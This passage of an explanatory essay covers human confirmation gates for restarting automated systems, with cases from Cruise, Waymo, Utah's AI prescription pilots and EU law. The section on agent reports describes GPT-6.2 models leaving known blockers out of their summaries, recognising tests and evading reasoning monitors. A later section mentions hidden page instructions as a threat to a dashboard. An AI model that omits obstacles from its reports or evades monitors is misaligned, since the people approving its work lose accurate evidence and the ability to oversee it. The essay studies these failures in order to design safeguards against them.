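Even that holds only if the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, 500 clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as about 1.2%. The cases also have to resemble later ones, and the count should restart with each new version of the software.

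A record with no disagreements is unlikely. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, by the company's own figure, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. The program therefore needs a rule for deciding which disagreements count as errors. In a separate Utah pilot, where a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, reviewers score each disagreement for risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

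The Utah Department of Commerce sets explicit pass marks for another pilot in the state's program: more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about one time in eight but have almost no chance of passing the second. Setting the marks in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

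The weekly sample in Nolla's third stage can find a common problem but is slow to find a rare one. Suppose physicians check 20 of 500 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong. After four weeks, there is a 45% chance they have seen no errors, and the system has issued about 20 bad prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but for a robot cell, an auditor should check every release that was unusually fast or led to another trip, plus a random sample of the rest.

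It also matters who does the reviewing. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team that oversees its pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the small sample behind its first results, and that the state has started an independent review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, but the state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. For Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

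The rule of three also applies to functional tests. Before Salem restarted, the manufacturer operated each new release mechanism 25 times, and the plant operated it ten more times in the breaker. Even if all 35 operations succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as almost 9%. More tests would lower that upper limit, but frequent operation was one of the suspected causes of the failures, so thousands of tests could wear out the installed parts. The company instead agreed to a bench test that included 1,000 trips with the automatic release mechanism. If none failed, the upper limit for that breaker would be 0.3%, although dirt and years of neglect could still make another breaker stick.

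### Planting a false "clear"

False "clear" readings are too rare to show how often people catch them, so an auditor may have to stage some. In the pump example, a supervisor could lock off the pump's power so it can't start during the drill, hang a red tag beside the pump, and make the fixed detector read "clear". An operator who walks to the pump finds the tag and reports it, while one who resets from the screen gets a message explaining that this was a drill.

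Airports run similar tests by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. Anthropic's planted command, described in the previous section, was also such a test.

If operators catch all of 29 planted "clears", the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10%, which is enough to support a tenfold credit. At one drill a month, that takes almost two and a half years. A plant can finish sooner by pooling the results of several operators, but one person who never checks may go unnoticed in the average.

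Drills also change the behavior they measure. If operators know that one "clear" in twenty is fake, they may look more carefully than they did when real hazards were one in a thousand. This helps while the drills continue, but the results overstate how well operators would do without them. Operators may also learn to recognize a drill, perhaps because it always happens on a weekday morning when the supervisor is around.

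The more serious danger is that someone mistakes a real hazard for a drill, or a drill for a real hazard, as happened in Hawaii. Operators should therefore treat every suspicious "clear" as real until the supervisor confirms otherwise. After the drill, the supervisor also has to remove the fake signal and have someone else check that it is gone, because a fake "clear" left in place bypasses the detector.

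## What changes when the controller is a learned AI system?

A pump's controller compares a gas reading with a limit that an engineer chose. A self-driving car's software has to interpret the scene around the car, and much of that software is learned, meaning its developers fitted it to huge numbers of examples instead of writing out every rule. A "clear" result depends on that interpretation, which can be wrong even when every sensor works.

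### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

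| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 s after | The taxi stops |
| 3.8 s after | It is moving again, and its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
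| 8.8 s after | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet from where it first stopped |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

After a crash, Cruise's software could either keep the car in place or pull it over out of traffic. In this case, it pulled the taxi over because it misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its estimate of the pedestrian's position was also wrong. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have counted as an acceptable place to stop, but the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the map.

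The software never recognized that a person was under the car. The car stopped the second time because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues this was fortunate, since the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

A human confirmation gate would have blocked the decision to start moving again after the first stop. A remote stop button would have been far less useful, because only seven seconds passed between the first and last stops.

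To prevent the dragging, the gate would have had to apply to the taxi's first stop. Cruise's design apparently treated "stopped at the side of the road" as the safe state, so the taxi still had to pull over after that stop. A rule that required confirmation only before the taxi resumed normal driving would not have prevented the dragging, because the taxi was still moving to its safe state.

The person confirming the decision would also have needed good evidence. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the company's remote staff had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the design allowed the car to pull over. The first message telling staff across the company that the car had probably dragged the pedestrian came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. A camera on the car's left side had shown her feet and lower legs the whole time. A useful release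 protocol would have required someone to check that camera's view or ask a person on the street to look under the car.

Software could also have kept the car stopped. It had tracked the woman as a pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan hit her. A person's disappearance from the data beside a collision is a reason to stay stopped, just as the train's disappearance near Fort Totten was a reason to stop.

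### What Cruise changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the collision detection software. The company wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary on October 2. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, recorded that all the driverless cars would get the update before returning to service.

The remedy in the notice is a better automatic decision, and the notice doesn't mention a human gate. That may have been reasonable, because a car that stops in traffic after every scrape can cause another crash. But the same type of software still makes the same type of decision.

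Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions by then was at most about half of one. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year could average between one and ten a year. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise could not show how well the update worked at that scale.

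### When every car asks at once

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). During the outage, driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars could handle dark traffic signals, which their software treats as four-way stops. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from remote staff first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

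The same staff can be ample one day and far too small the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 300 robotaxis and ten remote workers, who each take half a minute to answer a request for help. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, which makes 2.5 requests a minute, and the workers answer almost at once.

In a blackout, each car might reach a doubtful signal after three minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would send about 86 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 20. With 300 cars sharing those 20 answers, each car gets one every 15 minutes, so it drives for three minutes and waits for 12.

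In general, if *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of requests that staff can answer per minute, and *d* the minutes of driving between requests, then once the staff are fully busy

wait = *N*/*c* − *d*.

| Driving time between requests | Time until the answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Half a minute | 1 |
| 30 minutes | Half a minute | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
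| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 240 |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly, so real waits would be somewhat longer. The staff fall behind when the driving time drops below about 14½ minutes.

Doubling the staff to 20 would cut the wait in the last row to four and a half minutes, but 180 cars would still be stopped in the road. Preventing a queue would take 43 people, of whom only one or two would be busy on an ordinary day. Cutting each check to ten seconds would reduce the wait to two minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to look at an intersection properly, and staff under that pressure would probably start approving everything.

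Ten people can serve 300 cars only because the cars normally need help at different times. A blackout makes them all request help at the same time, much as a common-cause failure disables several sensors at once. Chemical plants could have the same problem if a storm trips dozens of pumps and one operator has to release them all.

Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting.

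Some cars may have been unable to request confirmation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire. A confirmation gate that depends on a phone network needs a plan for when the network fails.

### What Waymo changed

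During the blackout, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterward it announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for police and firefighters.

Telling the cars about the outage is a sensible way to reduce requests. If a single signal looks dark, the car's camera might be faulty, but a signal that looks dark inside a known blackout very likely has no power. The outage report also doesn't depend on the camera. One decision can then cover hundreds of cars, although a mistake in the report could mislead as many.

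This exit should be automatic, judging by the two questions used earlier to distinguish furnaces from spacecraft. The car can't safely stay in the intersection, and in a large outage nobody can answer in time. But the car needn't return to normal service automatically. It could cross carefully, park at the curb, and wait there for a person.

### Rules for driving on after a stop

Vehicle rules differ on who must confirm that a car may drive again. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver sits ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system stops the car and switches off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after switching the car off and on.

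That is a human confirmation gate with a latch, although switching the car off and on doesn't show that the driver has checked anything. The same regulation allows the car to drive off again by itself after an emergency maneuver that ends in a standstill, such as hard braking to avoid a crash. The difference makes sense because the road may be clear again within a second of a near miss, while a driver who has ignored several warnings may be ill or asleep.

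The EU has separate rules, Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver. After a crash or a safety stop, such a vehicle may resume normal operation only when an operator, the driving system's self-checks, or both have confirmed that it is safe.

Neither rule applies in San Francisco, and an accident like Cruise's could still happen under the European one. Self-checks can detect a dead camera or a faulty brake. On October 2 the hardware worked well enough, but the software misinterpreted what had happened, so a self-check that relied on that interpretation would have passed.

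### Mistakes that the whole fleet shares

If one detector in a batch has a broken wire, the others probably still work, but cars with the same software share its mistakes. If one car misjudges a collision with someone lying on the ground, the others are likely to misjudge it too, so a second car's agreement adds little evidence. For this type of error, *β*, the term used with voting sensors for the share of failures that affect all of them at once, is close to one.

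Shared software also has the advantage that one update can correct every car, whereas a railway has to replace faulty track circuits one at a time. But the update is new software, so miles driven with the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles without a failure, and showing that it occurs less than once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million. No company can drive that far before each update, so developers rely heavily on simulation, which includes only situations that somebody thought of or recorded.

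Learned systems have particular difficulty with unfamiliar situations. A model that classifies collisions as "front", "side" or "rear" will choose one of the three even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and it can assign that answer a high confidence score. The stall warning on Air France 447 similarly had no way to signal "unknown". Developers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but someone has to choose its threshold without having seen the cases that matter most.

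A learned model is likely to be less reliable than usual when it decides whether to leave a safe state. A system usually trips because something unusual has happened, so its sensor inputs afterward are also more likely to be unusual. For example, a model that is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary traffic can be right much less often in the minute after a crash.

Ordinary code can fail in the same way. A bad position estimate and a wrong map label were enough to cause Cruise's mistake, and neither requires machine learning. But with ordinary code, engineers can look for the fault beforehand by reading a rule such as the 60-knot cutoff and asking what happens below 60 knots. They can't do this with a learned model because it contains no such line.

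### When the controller writes the report

AI agents that write software or operate equipment usually summarize their work when they finish. A person who has to approve a restart may have little information beyond that summary.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a model might not mention that a missing file kept it from doing part of the task. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists this among the main findings of OpenAI's safety tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming agent, made the omissions substantially rarer.

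Those tests didn't involve restarting machines, but a restart report could easily contain the same omission. Suppose an agent has to run a leak test before a pump restarts, and the test won't run because the detector is offline. The report "Seal replaced, pump ready" may contain no false statement, but the approver will probably assume the pump passed the leak test.

Even occasional omissions matter. Take 1,000 trips, again with invented numbers:

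1. The leak test runs in 950 cases and never makes a mistake. It finds a leak in 95 of them and clears the other 855.
2. The test can't run in the remaining 50 cases. The agent reports this in 35 of them and leaves it out in 15.
3. The approver therefore receives 870 reports that look clean.
4. If half of the 15 untested pumps are leaking, about 7.5 of the 870 pumps will leak when they restart, or 0.9%.

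That is about nine times the 0.1% release threshold used earlier, even though the test is perfect. The assumption that half are leaking is deliberately high, because blocked checks and real hazards often have the same cause. Here, whatever damaged the pump may also have put the detector offline.

The detector should therefore send its result directly to the approver, not through the agent. If a required result is missing, the reset should stay locked and the pump should stay off. Telling the agent to be candid helps, as it did in Codex, but an approver can't tell from a clean report whether the agent followed that instruction.

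Drills like those described in the previous section may not work as well on AI models as on people. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that passes every drill might still behave differently when it detects no test, and its written reasoning is weak evidence against that.

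People also leave things out of reports. Before Cruise briefed state and federal regulators on October 3, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In those briefings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a failing connection, and waited for questions without pointing out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the briefings. Investigators hired by Cruise and General Motors found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators. It is safer for regulators, and for the person at a reset button, to specify the evidence they need than to rely on what the other side chooses to mention.

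### A dashboard that defaults to "not clear"

During the chemical emergency in Garden Grove, a developer built a small AI dashboard to collect information about the evacuation. *Decision authority*, a page on a personal GitHub site, describes the dashboard's safeguards. As a single developer's project, the dashboard shows how a human confirmation gate could work but provides little evidence that it does.

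The AI model gathers facts from sources, and ordinary code decides whether the dashboard may show an all-clear. The code keeps the evacuation marked as not lifted unless at least two sources, including an official one, agree that it is over. If the model reports a false all-clear because it misreads a web page, makes up an announcement, or follows a false instruction hidden in a page, the code keeps that all-clear off the dashboard.

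Other checks cover the source and age of the information. If the program fails to fetch new data, it leaves the time stamp on the old data unchanged. It also removes links to sources it did not retrieve on that run and deletes future dates. These checks prevent the stale "clear" described earlier.

The developer reports that all 198 automated tests pass, but that they fully cover only eight of twelve ways the dashboard could fail. The developer relies on a human reviewer to catch subtler errors, but a reviewer who sees 198 passes may be less inclined to look for them.

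The two-source rule would not have stopped the false all-clear on the first night in Garden Grove. Officials did lift the evacuation orders that night, and a news outlet repeating their announcement would have counted as the second source. Both would have relied on the same mistaken belief that the tank was under control. The dashboard can check whether officials have declared an emergency over, but not whether they are right.

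That limit is appropriate for this tool. Officials had a gauge, a drone and crews beside the tank, while the dashboard had web pages. The dashboard would be dangerous only if someone treated its "two sources agree" as a second opinion about the chemical.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and three of its articles bear on human confirmation gates.

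| Article | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system | The system can automatically log events throughout its life |
| 14 | The provider | People can understand the system's limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses it | Competent people with the necessary training and authority oversee it, and the deployer keeps its logs for at least six months |

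Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. But it has no general rule about who may restart a system after someone stops it. Its closest rule to a confirmation gate covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

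These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Road vehicles fall mostly under their own approval rules, and the amendments leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation.

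That law, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. Besides its rules on voluntary restarts and emergency stops, it requires machines whose behavior can evolve to keep to their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Their software must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior.

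The regulation is therefore clearer than the AI Act about restarting. Its restart rule covers a press that a learned system has stopped, with the same exception for harmless automatic restarts. The manufacturer will have to show that the exception applies, which is harder when the evidence comes from a learned model.

### Could the judgment be part of the model?

Some designers would train a model on thousands of careful human release decisions and let it decide, instead of asking a person each time.

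There are good arguments for letting a learned model act without human confirmation. Psychologists have found that even a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments often predicts outcomes as well as the expert, or slightly better, because it weighs the same facts the same way every time. A model also doesn't get tired, and it can respond to 300 cars at once. In the San Francisco blackout, requiring a person to confirm each decision helped to block the streets.

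The main difficulty is finding good decisions for the model to learn from. A model that approved every command would match 97% of the decisions Claude Code's users make, but it would stop nothing. Training on the records of a gate where people approve by habit would make that habit permanent. Designers would need cases where someone went to look and recorded what they found, including enough cases where the danger was still there. Most plants have too few such cases.

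A formula also leaves out whatever its designers didn't measure, such as the colleague's jacket on the fence of a robot cell.

The opposing view is that release must stay with an accountable person. Someone who must explain a wrong release has a reason to look carefully and the standing to refuse. An injured worker's family also has someone to question. In the experiments described earlier, people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their performance.

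Holding a person accountable for a decision doesn't give them the evidence they need to check it. A remote worker with 240 cars in the queue and half a minute for each is accountable mostly in the sense that they can be blamed. If the company has made a proper check impossible, whoever set the staffing and designed the queue is responsible.

The two views conflict less if the model can block a release but not grant one. It could monitor every trip, compare it with past cases, and keep the system stopped when something looks wrong. It couldn't directly cause a false all-clear, though people may come to treat the absence of a block as approval. Its mistakes would mainly cause delays, which are tolerable for a press but much less so for a car stopped in an intersection.

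Where waiting does real harm, an accountable person can approve a rule in advance instead of approving each release. The rule for a blackout might let cars cross dark traffic signals at low speed, but only inside an area where the power company has confirmed the outage and only until a set time. That person has time to think, can test the rule in simulation, and can withdraw it for the whole fleet at once. Such a rule suits dark signals because they are numerous and much alike. When a car has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian, someone should still look under the car before it moves.
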